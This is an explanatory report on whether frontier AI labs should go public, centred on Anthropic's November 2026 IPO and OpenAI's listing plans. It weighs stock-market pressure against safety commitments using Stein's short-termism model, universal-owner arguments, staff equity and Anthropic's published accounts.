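# Should frontier AI labs go public? Stock market pressure, safety commitments and corporate control

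## What going public means for an AI lab, and which labs have done it

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. This requires vast numbers of specialised chips and data centres to house them. For most of their history, the leading labs have spent more than they earned, and investors have covered the difference. Some labs are part of large technology companies, such as Alphabet, that have had public shareholders for decades. Others began as private companies and raised money from a limited group of funds and business partners.

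A company goes public, or lists, when it first sells shares to the general public in an initial public offering (IPO). The shares then trade on a stock exchange. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the lab xAI, listed in June 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed on 19 November. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has filed preliminary papers and expects to list in 2027.

The labs have also published safety promises, some of which could reduce their sales. Critics of listing fear that stock market investors will gradually push the labs to weaken them. Defenders reply that private investors want a return just as much, and that a listed lab at least has to publish its financial accounts.

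### Raising money in private

A private company raises money in rounds. In each round it sells new shares at a negotiated price to a small group of buyers, typically venture capital funds, asset managers, state investment funds and other technology companies. Anthropic (2026) reports that it raised $65 billion this way in May 2026 at a "post-money" valuation of $965 billion, meaning the agreed value of the whole company including the new cash. The new investors therefore received a little under 7% of the company ($65 billion divided by $965 billion).

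Private investors have no daily market price for their shares and no easy way to sell them. In exchange, they often negotiate rights that ordinary shareholders don't get, such as a board seat, regular private financial reports or a veto over certain decisions. Investors can therefore influence how a lab is run even before it goes public.

AI labs can raise very large sums privately, but private money can also run short. Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, reminded staff that the company had raised $122 billion in March 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), OpenAI set out in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then cut the target to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion after investors showed less interest than it had hoped. The article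 gives no source for these figures. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*, also described OpenAI as struggling to close a $20 billion round at $1.25 trillion.

Going public can also make it easier to borrow. Business Chief's *Why are OpenAI's Executives Divided on its IPO?* quotes Friar on the limits of equity, or money raised by selling shares: "At our scale, raising equity forever doesn't make any sense." Friar said the advantages of being public include access to convertible debt, which lenders can later swap for shares, and investment-grade debt, which rating agencies judge unlikely to default. Private companies can borrow too, but lenders usually find it easier to price a loan to a company with published accounts and traded shares.

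### What an IPO sells, and to whom

A company that wants to list in the United States writes a prospectus on Form S-1, setting out its business, finances, risks and control. It can first send a confidential draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, without committing to go public. When Anthropic (2026) submitted its draft on 1 June, it had not set a price or a number of shares, and it said the step gave it "the option to go public".

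Investment banks, as underwriters, then gauge demand from buyers, agree on a price with the company, buy the shares and resell them. Anthropic advertised a range of $70 to $78 a share, and demand raised the final price to $83. Large funds normally buy most of the shares in an IPO, but Anthropic gave individuals more access than usual. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for retail investors, meaning people buying on their own account.

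Reported totals for the offering differ because they count different shares. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced an offering of 980,000,000 shares at $83, or $81.3 billion. News reports widely repeated that figure, and Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, still put the proceeds at $81 billion on 30 November. That figure excludes a further 147,000,000 shares that the underwriting banks had a 30-day option to buy at the same price. Such options are common and help banks steady trading in the first weeks. The banks used theirs in full, so when the sale closed on 20 November it came to 1,127,000,000 shares and about $93.5 billion before the banks' fees. About $91.6 billion of this went to Anthropic, and the remaining $2 billion or so went to existing shareholders who sold some of their stock.

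Alongside the public sale, Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of a separate class of shares, also at $83, in a private placement with seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. That brings the total to about $119.5 billion. Some press reports gave $107.3 billion, which adds the placement to the smaller figure of $81.3 billion for the public sale. More than a fifth of the money in the largest IPO on record came from companies that make chips, run data centres or build rival models, and they bought on terms that the general public could not get or did not need.

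A share normally carries a claim on future profits and a vote. Anthropic has several classes of shares with different voting power, so its public buyers got less say in the company than shareholders normally have.

### The day after

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reports that Anthropic's shares opened on Nasdaq at $111.50, 34% above the IPO price, and fell to about $107 by midday. The opening price valued the company at more than $2 trillion. On those figures, the IPO sold only about 6% of Anthropic to new shareholders.

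Anthropic received none of the first-day rise because it had already sold its shares at $83. After a listing, investors mostly trade with each other, but the share price still matters to the company, which pays staff partly in shares, may want to sell more of them later, and has executives whose personal wealth rises and falls with the price. A listed lab's valuation changes every few seconds while the exchange is open, whereas a private lab's changes when it negotiates a new funding round, perhaps once or twice a year.

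A company listed in the United States publishes its results every quarter, and analysts publish forecasts of them. The share price usually falls when results miss the forecasts, even if the business grew. Forecasts for a company like Anthropic rest on guesses about a distant future and can be very far apart. A month before Anthropic's shares opened at a value above $2 trillion, the research firm New Constructs said the company might be worth as little as $144 billion.

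As a private company, OpenAI had no listed shares and no duty to publish its revenue. Outsiders learned the figure from the press in early December, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% short of an internal target. AI stocks fell on the news.

Going public makes it easier for employees to sell their shares. Before a listing, they can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale. Afterwards, they can sell on any trading day, subject to insider trading rules, once an initial waiting period (often up to six months) has ended. Employees who have sold can more easily afford to resign over a disagreement, while the wealth of those who still hold their shares depends on the company's next quarterly results.

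Shareholders of a listed company elect directors and can put proposals to a vote. They can also sue directors who breach their fiduciary duty (the legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and its shareholders), or sue the company if it misled the market. Private shareholders have versions of the same rights, but listing opens them to anyone who can afford a share and gives the SEC far more to police. Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, counts this scrutiny in favour of listing. In an April interview quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), she spoke of a "credentializing moment": "people are checking your balance sheet, the SEC is governing you and so on".

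### A promise that could cost revenue

In this report, a safety commitment is a lab's published promise about when it will test, restrict, delay or stop developing or releasing a model. Many of these commitments cost little, and only those that could keep a finished product off the market are relevant to going public.

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause could hurt Anthropic financially, because a model that most customers cannot buy earns little, while the company still has to pay for the chips that trained it and competitors go on selling their models. Amodei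 also postponed the training of the next model by at least six weeks, and may extend the delay if the work on security and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) has not gone far enough by January.

The shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This counts against the simplest worry about listing, that investors would immediately punish any delay. I wouldn't give it much weight, though, because it covers a single morning, and the same essay called for laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals too. The delay also didn't affect the models already on sale. A pause long enough to make the company miss its quarterly targets would be a harder test.

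Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has "at many points" given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. This is his own judgement, and nearly all of the period it covers was before the listing.

### Who owns the main developers

| Developer | Ownership | Public shareholders since | Offering or plans |
|---|---|---|---|
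| Google DeepMind (Gemini) | Part of Alphabet | 2004 | Long listed |
| Microsoft | Listed company | 1986 | Long listed |
| Meta (Muse) | Listed company | 2012 | Long listed, as Facebook at first |
| Zhipu | Listed company | 2026, Hong Kong | IPO |
| MiniMax | Listed company | 2026, Hong Kong | IPO |
| xAI (Grok) | Part of SpaceX | June 2026 | IPO at $135 a share |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Listed company | 19 November 2026, Nasdaq | IPO at $83 a share: $93.5 billion, plus $26.0 billion placed privately |
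| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Private company under a nonprofit's control | Not listed | Announced a confidential filing on 8 June 2026; 2027 "most likely" |
| Mistral, DeepSeek | Private companies | Not listed | |

The companies in the table are very different investments. Alphabet is a search and advertising business that also trains frontier models, so a late model is one item among many in its results. SpaceX is similar. xAI merged into it before the listing, so investors would "primarily be buying a space company with an AI business", in the words of Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026). SpaceX shares rose 19% on their first day, and its market value passed $2.5 trillion within a week, Fortune reported. Anthropic is the first very large listed company that sells little besides AI. If stock market pressure can change how a lab treats safety, the effect should be easiest to see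 at Anthropic, but the company has been listed for only a few weeks.

### OpenAI's plans

OpenAI announced its confidential filing on 8 June, saying "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." It had not decided on timing, and said a listing might be some way off because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company", which it did not name. The statement is still useful evidence that listing would constrain OpenAI in some way, because the company admitted this despite having good reason to keep future shareholders happy.

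OpenAI's expected listing date has shifted since then. In August, Friar told staff that the company would be public in 2027, or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September, the chief executive, Sam Altman, called 2026 an ill-advised time to list. In early November, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*), which EconoTimes narrowed to the first half of the year. Most recently, on 8 December, Brockman said that OpenAI will list when it thinks the time is right, and that 2027 is "most likely" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *OpenAI's 'leader in waiting' Greg Brockman on going public*).

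OpenAI's preparation for going public already affects its staff. On 3 December Brockman told them in a memo that the company's "north star" would now be "time-discounted revenue", which gives more weight to sales made sooner, in place of measures such as weekly users. He told them to plan around six months rather than two years. He also advised them to accept the pressures that go with a disciplined business "but resist those which get in the way of the mission" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*).

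Brockman did tie the closer attention to business metrics to becoming a public company, but the memo is weak evidence that the prospect of an IPO was already causing short-termism (giving up long-run value to improve results that investors see soon). Constantin reports that the six-month horizon was due to the speed of the field ("two years is an eternity in AI"), and Brockman kept room for long-term bets such as drug development. OpenAI was also behind on revenue and short of investors for its private round, so it might well have sent a similar memo without an IPO in prospect.

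### Three questions

"Should frontier labs go public?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether a lab needs the money. Friar argues that public markets are "much bigger than the private markets", which matters if computing power decides who wins. But OpenAI raised $122 billion privately in March, more than Anthropic raised from its IPO and private placement combined. OpenAI had trouble raising another $20 billion later in the year, though, which supports Friar's argument.

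Another question is whether listing adds pressure beyond what private investors already apply. A listed Anthropic should be compared with the same company in private hands, which had $65 billion in new funding and backers expecting a return on a $965 billion valuation, and so was under commercial pressure too. A daily share price and quarterly forecasts may add a lot to that pressure or only a little.

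The last question is whether a lab's governance can resist the pressure, wherever it comes from. Anthropic and OpenAI have each given a body distinct from their ordinary shareholders some power to put the mission first. Anthropic's is a trust whose members have no financial stake, and OpenAI's is a nonprofit foundation. If these bodies can make a lab keep a promise that costs investors money, even when investors object, listing is much less dangerous than its critics fear. If they cannot, the promises were already at risk while the labs were private.

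## Economic arguments for and against listing

### Influence at the frontier

Anthropic has long justified its existence with an argument that also supports going public. It argues that several companies will build very capable AI whatever any one of them decides. A lab whose models match the best can set practices that rivals copy, get a hearing from governments and study the safety of the most advanced systems, but it can do much less of this if it falls behind. Keeping up costs more every year, so on this reasoning a safety-minded lab should list if public markets hold the most money.

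Anthropic's founders acted on similar reasoning from the start. They left OpenAI with their own ideas about how to develop AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), and chose to build a competitor.

However, a lab has to keep pace with its rivals to have this influence, which limits how differently it can behave. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does. He also reads the prospectus as a warning to investors that the company will lose to its rivals unless it builds AI that improves AI. On that reading, the IPO funds the race that Anthropic says it wants to slow. Amodei did unilaterally postpone a training run a month later, though only by weeks so far.

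In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School study mission guardians, people with the power to put a company's mission above its investors' wishes. They argue that guardians at one or two labs will do society little good because "unguarded" companies will rush to take the business that the guarded ones give up. If so, a guarded lab's presence at the frontier helps society only when rivals copy its safer practices or governments require them.

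Other labs have copied Anthropic to some extent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within a year of Anthropic publishing its first in 2023. But Anthropic was then private and a small fraction of its present size, so this is better evidence that a lab near the frontier can influence others than that it needs a stock market listing to do so.

### Spreading the gains

A second argument for listing is that it should spread the wealth from AI more widely, because anyone can buy shares in a listed company. If AI produces enormous wealth and a few insiders own the labs, the wealth will go to them. Amodei shares this worry. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) quotes his warning about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

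The IPO did little to reduce that concentration. At the IPO price, the part of the offering reserved for individual investors was worth at most about $19 billion, compared with about $140 billion for the seven co-founders' stakes. The $140 billion estimate is based on ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), which values the 80% they have promised to donate at $112 billion.

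New shareholders also buy in later, and at a higher price, than employees. Employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Public investors paid $83 or more, so they will gain only if Anthropic does better than buyers expected in November, and they will share in the losses if it does worse.

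Pension funds and index funds will also pass some of the gains to people who never choose to buy an AI stock. Still, an IPO is probably not the best way to spread the wealth. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* describes a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders for a national fund that would receive half the shares of the big AI companies. That would transfer far more wealth to the public, at the expense of the existing owners.

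### Many small owners in place of a few large ones

Fan and Nguyen (2025) explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that venture capital funds often hold most of the votes in a start-up and so control its board, which lets them hire and fire managers, approve the budget and decide whether to sell the company. They cite the software company NetScaler, where one fund ended up with 60% of the shares and the founder with 3%. Listing brings in many owners, none of whom can exercise this control alone. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* makes the same point about Anthropic, which would rely less on Google and Amazon if it listed.

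The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue that people act on their conscience only when they feel responsible for the result, which is a reason to doubt that small shareholders are safer owners. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* note, applies this argument to AI labs. Suppose a reckless bidder wants to take over a company and offers a shareholder $1,000 more than her shares are worth. She would pay $50,000 to stop the takeover if the decision were hers alone. But if her shares have only a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome, refusing is worth five cents to her and costs her $1,000, so she sells, as do all the other shareholders who feel the same way.

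Anthropic's founders have enough votes to block a bid like that, which protects the company from its small shareholders but also leaves those shareholders unable to check anyone's power. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are also still involved. All three bought shares in the private placement, and a lab depends on such companies for chips and data centres as well as money. *Amoral Drift* quotes Altman telling an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. A lab with $100 billion in cash can choose among suppliers of computing power, so listing reduces this dependence somewhat, but the same amount raised from private investors would have the same effect.

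Listing also forces a lab to publish more about itself. Many supporters of listing consider this the best argument for it, though the argument depends more on law than on economics.

### Pressure to grow

The main argument against listing is that pressure from the share price will make a lab reluctant to hold back a model. People who buy shares at a valuation of $1 trillion or $2 trillion are paying for years of growth that hasn't happened yet. Holding back a model slows growth, and if growth falls short of their expectations, the share price falls, which hurts both the staff and the company.

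The AI industry needs very large growth, and companies with large computing bills cannot easily wait for revenue. Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), in *The short seller’s argument nobody on the coming mega IPO roadshow wants*, cites a Bain & Company estimate that the industry needs $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to justify its spending on computing, and that it will fall $800 billion short. He adds that Oracle has signed data centre leases of 15 to 19 years, while its customers' contracts often last five years.

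Private investors want growth too, and finance theory offers another reason to doubt that listing would make a lab less patient. If a delay makes a company more valuable in the long run, investors should bid up the shares as soon as they hear of it, so even a trader who plans to sell tomorrow would gain. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* sets out this argument and describes how it can fail, for example when prices swing for reasons unrelated to the business and investors charge companies more for capital as a result.

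### Stein's model of short-termism

Jeremy Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) showed that managers may sacrifice long-term profits even when investors are perfectly rational. Investors cannot see everything a manager does, so they use today's earnings to estimate future earnings. This tempts the manager to raise today's earnings in hidden ways that cost the company more later, such as neglecting customers or charging them too much.

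In a simplified version, the manager puts a weight *a* on today's share price and 1 − *a* on the company's long-run value. Each extra dollar of visible earnings raises the company's market value by *k* dollars. The manager secretly moves *b* dollars of earnings from the future to the present, which destroys *b*²/2 dollars of value later. The first few dollars moved destroy little value, but each further dollar destroys more than the last.

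The manager therefore chooses *b* to maximise

*akb* − (1 − *a*)*b*²/2.

Moving one more dollar adds *ak* to the first term and takes (1 − *a*)*b* from the second. The manager stops when the two are equal, which gives

*b* = *ak*/(1 − *a*).

A value of 4 for *k* is reasonable. If investors treat a fifth of any earnings surprise as permanent and discount permanent income at 5%, an extra dollar of earnings today adds 0.2/0.05 = 4 dollars to the company's value.

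| Weight on today's price (*a*) | Price response (*k*) | Earnings moved forward (*b*) | Value lost later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Raising the weight on today's price from 0.2 to 0.5 makes the loss 16 times as large. The last row shows why Stein thought start-ups were less exposed. Investors in a young company learn little about its future from this quarter's earnings, so *k* is small and the company gains little by inflating them. Stein repeats a joke among analysts of high-tech start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Anthropic's earnings have turned positive, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus.

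### Why investors who see it coming don't stop it

Investors know the manager's incentives, so when *a* is 0.5 they expect the company to inflate its earnings by 4, and they subtract 4 from whatever it reports. They value the company correctly, but it still loses 8.

An honest manager who moved no earnings forward would do worse, because investors would subtract 4 from her earnings anyway and undervalue the company by 16. She gives the share price half the weight, so she would count that as a loss of 8. Moving earnings forward costs her only 4, half of the later damage. Everyone would be better off if she moved nothing forward and investors trusted her not to, but once they trusted her she could gain by cheating. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

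Suppose an AI lab could release a model in the last month of a quarter or spend two more months testing it. The earlier release brings in revenue sooner. Outsiders can see that revenue, but they can't easily tell how much testing the lab skipped or how good the testing was. Any harm from releasing early comes later. Investors might suspect that every lab cuts testing short and value them all slightly lower, in which case a lab that tested fully would gain nothing by it.

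Stein's model assumes that investors can't see the manager's choice. He expected companies to be least likely to cut the spending that investors can observe most easily, such as a new factory. A pause that a chief executive announces in an essay is highly visible, so the 7% rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of Amodei's announcement is only weak evidence against the model. If Stein is right, any damage is more likely to appear in less visible decisions, such as how many weeks a safety team gets or whether it reruns a test with an ambiguous result. Because such decisions are hard to observe, short-termism is also hard to measure, as Stein admitted.

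Listing could raise or lower *a*. In Stein's model, managers care more about today's price when they expect to sell shares, when a takeover is likely or when the company will soon need to issue new stock. Anthropic's founders don't need to fear a takeover. They sold nearly $2 billion of shares in the IPO, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026), but this is a small part of what they own. Managers of a private lab that raises money every few months also care about its valuation, so *a* could even fall after an IPO that raises enough money to last for years.

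Listing probably makes more difference to what investors can see. A fund with a board seat can ask why the company cut a test short, while most public shareholders have only the published figures. Stein notes that well-informed backers reduce the need to impress the stock market. But a director who knows the test was cut short may not object.

The economist Michael Jensen, whom Stein was answering, favoured market pressure because he thought it stopped managers from wasting shareholders' money on pet projects. Labs committing hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres might benefit from some of that discipline. Stein accepted that pressure has benefits but doubted that it would remove only the bad projects.

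### Losses that shareholders don't bear

In Stein's model, a company that focuses on the short term bears the resulting losses itself. An AI accident could also harm people who own no part of the lab, and the law generally limits shareholders' losses to the value of their shares.

A hypothetical lab worth $1 trillion is deciding whether to release a model without further testing. Early release has a 99% chance of adding $50 billion to the lab's value and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of damage in total, including the destruction of the lab. The shareholders' expected gain is $49.5 billion and their expected loss is $10 billion (1% of $1 trillion), so they come out $39.5 billion ahead and should favour release. For society as a whole, the expected loss is $100 billion (1% of $10 trillion), so release leaves it $50.5 billion worse off.

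The shareholders would accept up to about a 4.8% risk of catastrophe, while society should accept no more than about 0.5%. A larger catastrophe would lower society's limit but not the shareholders'.

All of this is equally true of a private lab. A venture fund cannot lose more than it invested either, and it may be more willing to gamble than a pension fund because it expects a few big successes to pay for many failures. Listing matters here only if it changes who makes the decision or what they care about.

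### Investors who own everything

Some of the new owners may care about more than the lab. A large index fund holds shares in nearly every listed company, so it would lose money if an AI accident damaged the rest of the economy. Writers on pension funds call such an investor a "universal owner" and argue that it should want companies to avoid harming one another. If listing moves a lab's shares from specialised backers to universal owners, the lab's shareholders should become more cautious.

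In the example above, suppose that $5 trillion of the $10 trillion in damage falls on other listed companies. An investor who owns 1% of the lab and nothing else expects to gain $395 million from early release. An investor who owns 1% of every listed company expects the same $495 million gain from the good outcome but a $600 million loss from the bad one, and so should oppose the release. The highest risk this investor would accept is about 0.8%, much closer to society's limit than to the single-company owner's. A universal owner also has less reason to want a race, since it gains nothing when one of its labs takes customers from another.

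This result is fragile because chip makers and cloud companies also profit when labs release models quickly. If early release adds $100 billion to the value of those companies, the universal owner's expected gain rises to nearly $1.5 billion and the owner favours release again. Axios expects most institutions to "effectively index" the big AI companies, which buy from and invest in each other. An investor with much of its money in that group would lose a good deal from a slowdown. The investor's calculation excludes the remaining $4 trillion of damage, which falls on people and property outside the stock market.

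A more practical objection is that universal owners at Anthropic would have little power to act on their caution, because its public shareholders have few votes. Its founders and staff have the most influence, and they hold an unusually large share of their wealth in the company. Listing will let them sell some of their stock and diversify, which by the same reasoning should make them somewhat more careful.

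### Staff paid in shares

Hart and Zingales argue that listed companies gradually drop their social commitments, a process they call "amoral drift", because of the threat of takeover and directors' belief that they must maximise shareholder value. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against this by shielding their boards from investors, but overlooked the danger from "superstakeholders", the indispensable employees and suppliers to whom they gave large amounts of equity. A few hundred researchers can cripple a lab by leaving, which an ordinary shareholder cannot do by selling.

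The note's main example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit board dismissed Altman. By Fan and Nguyen's count, nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft offered jobs to all of them. Employees had been hoping to sell shares to outside investors, who began to pull out after the dismissal and considered valuing the shares at zero. Within days, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. Employees were able to sell in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

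Money is a plausible motive here, but by the note's own account this is only speculation. In their letter, the employees wrote that the board was incompetent and had undermined the company's mission, and people with no shares might well have agreed.

OpenAI was also a private company at the time, so employees' financial interests can overpower a safety-minded board even without stock market pressure. Listing might have made the situation easier for the board in one respect, because OpenAI's employees stood to lose a rare chance to sell their shares, while employees of a listed company have many chances to sell.

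On the other hand, employees of a listed lab can watch their wealth change by the minute. By Cameron's figures, Anthropic employees' options and other equity were worth nearly $250 billion at the IPO price and over $270 billion at the first day's close. They hold about 2.9 billion options and shares, so each dollar change in the share price changes the value of their holdings by about $2.9 billion. *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reports that they could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day, but many must wait until spring to sell most of them. Until then they have a strong interest in the share price at one particular time, which is the kind of interest that raises *a* in Stein's model. Jensen believed that managers who owned more stock would take a longer view, but this works only if they intend to keep the stock.

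Anthropic seems to be aware of the problem. Fore, citing Axios, writes that the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI work for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate admitted on an anonymous forum to answering that they would not be happy. The question may put off a few people who are mainly interested in money, but Anthropic can't learn much from the answers about how someone will behave when they have $10 million at stake.

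*Amoral Drift* considers paying staff more shares if the lab meets safety targets and fewer if it has accidents. But safety is hard to measure, and whoever measures it would need to be independent of the people being paid. The note suggests a body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake. Timing is a harder problem, because such awards usually pay out after about three years and the damage from today's research may take much longer to appear. Few recruits would accept waiting decades for their pay.

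A lab could instead pay staff in cash and raise the money by selling bonds on which it owes more if it abandons its mission. According to the note, too few investors would probably buy them, partly because a private start-up can't sell to the general public. A listed lab could at least offer such bonds to the millions of ordinary people who might accept a lower return for the sake of safety, an argument for listing that its defenders rarely make.

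### Whether the fortunes will pay for safety

Supporters of the IPO count it as a benefit that some of the staff's money may go to safety work. The co-founders have pledged $112 billion, and ABC News reports that Anthropic will also put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund and match employees' gifts of equity with its own shares. Even a small part of this would be a very large sum for AI safety research, which has so far relied on a few donors.

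The money may be slow to arrive, or may go to other causes. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Employees may also prefer to support global health or animal welfare. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, a post written before the listing, recommends giving more now, before the expected money arrives. Its author was considering a gift of $100,000 that would raise one organisation's funding by 9% that year but by only 1% the next, if the expected money came. The post also acknowledges that Anthropic might fail or that its staff might want to fund different things.

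Others worry more about the donors' opinions than about the amount. *Possible Anthropic billionaires*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to find the most useful ways to give), points out that Anthropic's employees will probably be pro-Anthropic. If these employees become the main source of funds, researchers may hesitate to criticise the company, and groups that want to stop frontier development may struggle to raise money. Donors could avoid some of this by letting independent people choose the grants.

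The co-founders' pledges to give money away don't weaken their interest in the share price. A 10% fall from the IPO price would reduce the value of what they have pledged by about $11 billion. Someone who plans to spend the money on saving lives may care more about that loss than someone who plans to spend it on luxuries, and may find it easier to justify a decision that prevents it.

### A step that is hard to reverse

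Listing is hard to reverse because a lab that wants to go private again has to buy out its public shareholders. For Anthropic, buying back just the shares it sold in the IPO would have cost about $110 billion at the first day's closing price, roughly $16 billion more than the offering raised, and shareholders normally demand a premium. Companies sometimes leave the stock market, as Twitter did when Elon Musk bought it for $44 billion in 2022, but few buyers could afford a frontier lab. If nobody yet knows how listing affects safety, this is a reason to wait, since a private lab can still list later. OpenAI made a related point in June, when it said that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company.

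Waiting to list is useful only if the lab learns something in the meantime, and OpenAI can. By the middle of 2027 it should have seen several sets of quarterly results from Anthropic, and perhaps how investors react to a delay that costs significant revenue. But waiting may be as irreversible as listing. A lab that runs short of computing power for a year could lose its best researchers and customers to a competitor and never catch up, so the case for waiting depends on the lab's finances.

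## Company accounts: does a lab need public money?

Anthropic had to publish its accounts in its prospectus, giving outsiders their first good test of whether a frontier lab needs money from the stock market. The accounts suggest that Anthropic could have kept running for years as a private company. Whether it could also have paid for all the computing power it has ordered depends on when the payments are due and how fast revenue grows.

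### What Anthropic earned and held

Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.2 billion, more than half of it from the third quarter. Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026), though few companies of any size grow by 47% in three months.

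Costs grew too. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as attributing the loss to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

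Operating cash flow, the cash a business receives from its operations minus the cash it spends running them, was also positive. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts it at $3.93 billion for the first half of the year and notes that Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141 billion in its history and still had $131 billion of it in October. It had therefore reached the frontier on about $10 billion of its investors' money.

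| Anthropic's figures | Amount | Date or period | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $33.2 billion | January to September 2026 | Sales to customers |
| Operating loss | $1.3 billion | January to September 2026 | Running costs, including non-cash charges, minus revenue |
| Operating cash flow | $3.9 billion | January to June 2026 | Cash from operations, before buying equipment |
| Cash before the offering | $122 billion | Accounts to 30 June 2026 | Cash and short-term investments |
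| Liquidity before the offering | $146.6 billion | 30 September 2026 | Cash, short-term investments and an available credit line |
| Proceeds of the share sales | $117.6 billion | 20 November 2026 | Anthropic's receipts from the IPO and private placement, before fees |
| Commitments | $895.4 billion | Filing of 2 November 2026 | Signed purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing |

### A $104 billion loss

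Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 and $23.3 billion for the third quarter, or about $104 billion in total. Only about $1.3 billion of this was an operating loss. Most of the rest came from revaluing convertible notes.

Suppose a company borrows $1 billion and gives the lender the right to take 10 million shares instead of repayment. The shares are worth $100 each at the time, so the lender's claim is worth $1 billion either way. If the shares rise to $400, the claim is worth $4 billion. If the company carries the debt at market value, it has to record the extra $3 billion as a loss, although it has paid nothing. Once the lender takes the shares, the company no longer owes the debt.

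Anthropic reported a huge loss because its value had risen so much. The loss reflects a cost to the other shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company than they would if it had waited and sold shares at the higher price. But it didn't use any cash that could have bought chips. Mowshowitz regards the notes as effectively converted already.

According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI lost $20.92 billion on its operations, on revenue of $13.07 billion, but its net loss was $60.4 billion. The gap of about $40 billion was again due largely to revaluations. The big difference is that most of OpenAI's operating loss was money it really spent.

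### Cash against commitments

Anthropic already had $122 billion, and the $117.6 billion from the share sales brings the total to about $240 billion, or slightly less after fees. The company's commitments come to $895.4 billion, about $656 billion more than that total.

The commitments have grown quickly. In June, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* counted just over $180 billion in the company's own announcements. A leaked draft of the prospectus listed $518 billion in September, according to Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026), and Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion in late October. These counts don't all cover the same contracts, but Anthropic was also signing new ones during this period.

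Anthropic will pay the $895.4 billion over about two decades, mostly out of revenue, so the timing matters more than the total. Several of the largest known contracts end much sooner, so the payments are probably larger in the early years. The SpaceX contract runs to May 2029, Broadcom is due to supply Google-designed chips from 2027 to 2031, and Anthropic has promised to spend over $100 billion with Amazon within ten years.

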